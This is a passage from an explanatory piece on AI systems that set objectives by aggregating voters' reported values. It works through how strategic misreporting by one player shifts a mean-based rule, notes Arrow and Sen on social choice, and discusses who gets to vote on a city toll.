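where η is the players' average selfishness, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a questionable way to represent a vote. Selfish players push η towards 1, which favours total production, but a selfish player who collects few apples would do better under a principal that cares about the worst off. The paper releases code for the game but reports no experimental results.

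Voters may also misreport. Suppose three players report their own selfishness, and η is the mean of their reports. One tax policy leads them to collect 10, 6 and 2 apples, and another leads to 5, 5 and 4. The first scores higher whenever η is above one third. If the honest reports are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, η is 0.3 and the principal chooses the second, more equal policy. If the third player reports 1 instead, η rises to 0.47 and the principal switches to the first. Using the median report, which stays at 0.2, would prevent this but would ignore how strongly the third player disagrees. Zhang and colleagues leave truthful reporting and the protection of minority views as open problems.

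No voting rule can settle these questions on technical grounds alone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen for the claim that people's assessments of their own welfare are not enough to define a coherent social objective. A society also has to make collective judgements about which values to pursue, and some people will disagree with the result.

The city also has to decide who may vote. Zhang and colleagues note that their framework depends on including everyone with a stake in the outcome. If only drivers voted on the toll, they could choose an objective that counts their own gains and the running costs but not the harm to residents. Under that objective, the city would pay drivers 1.03 for every fast trip.
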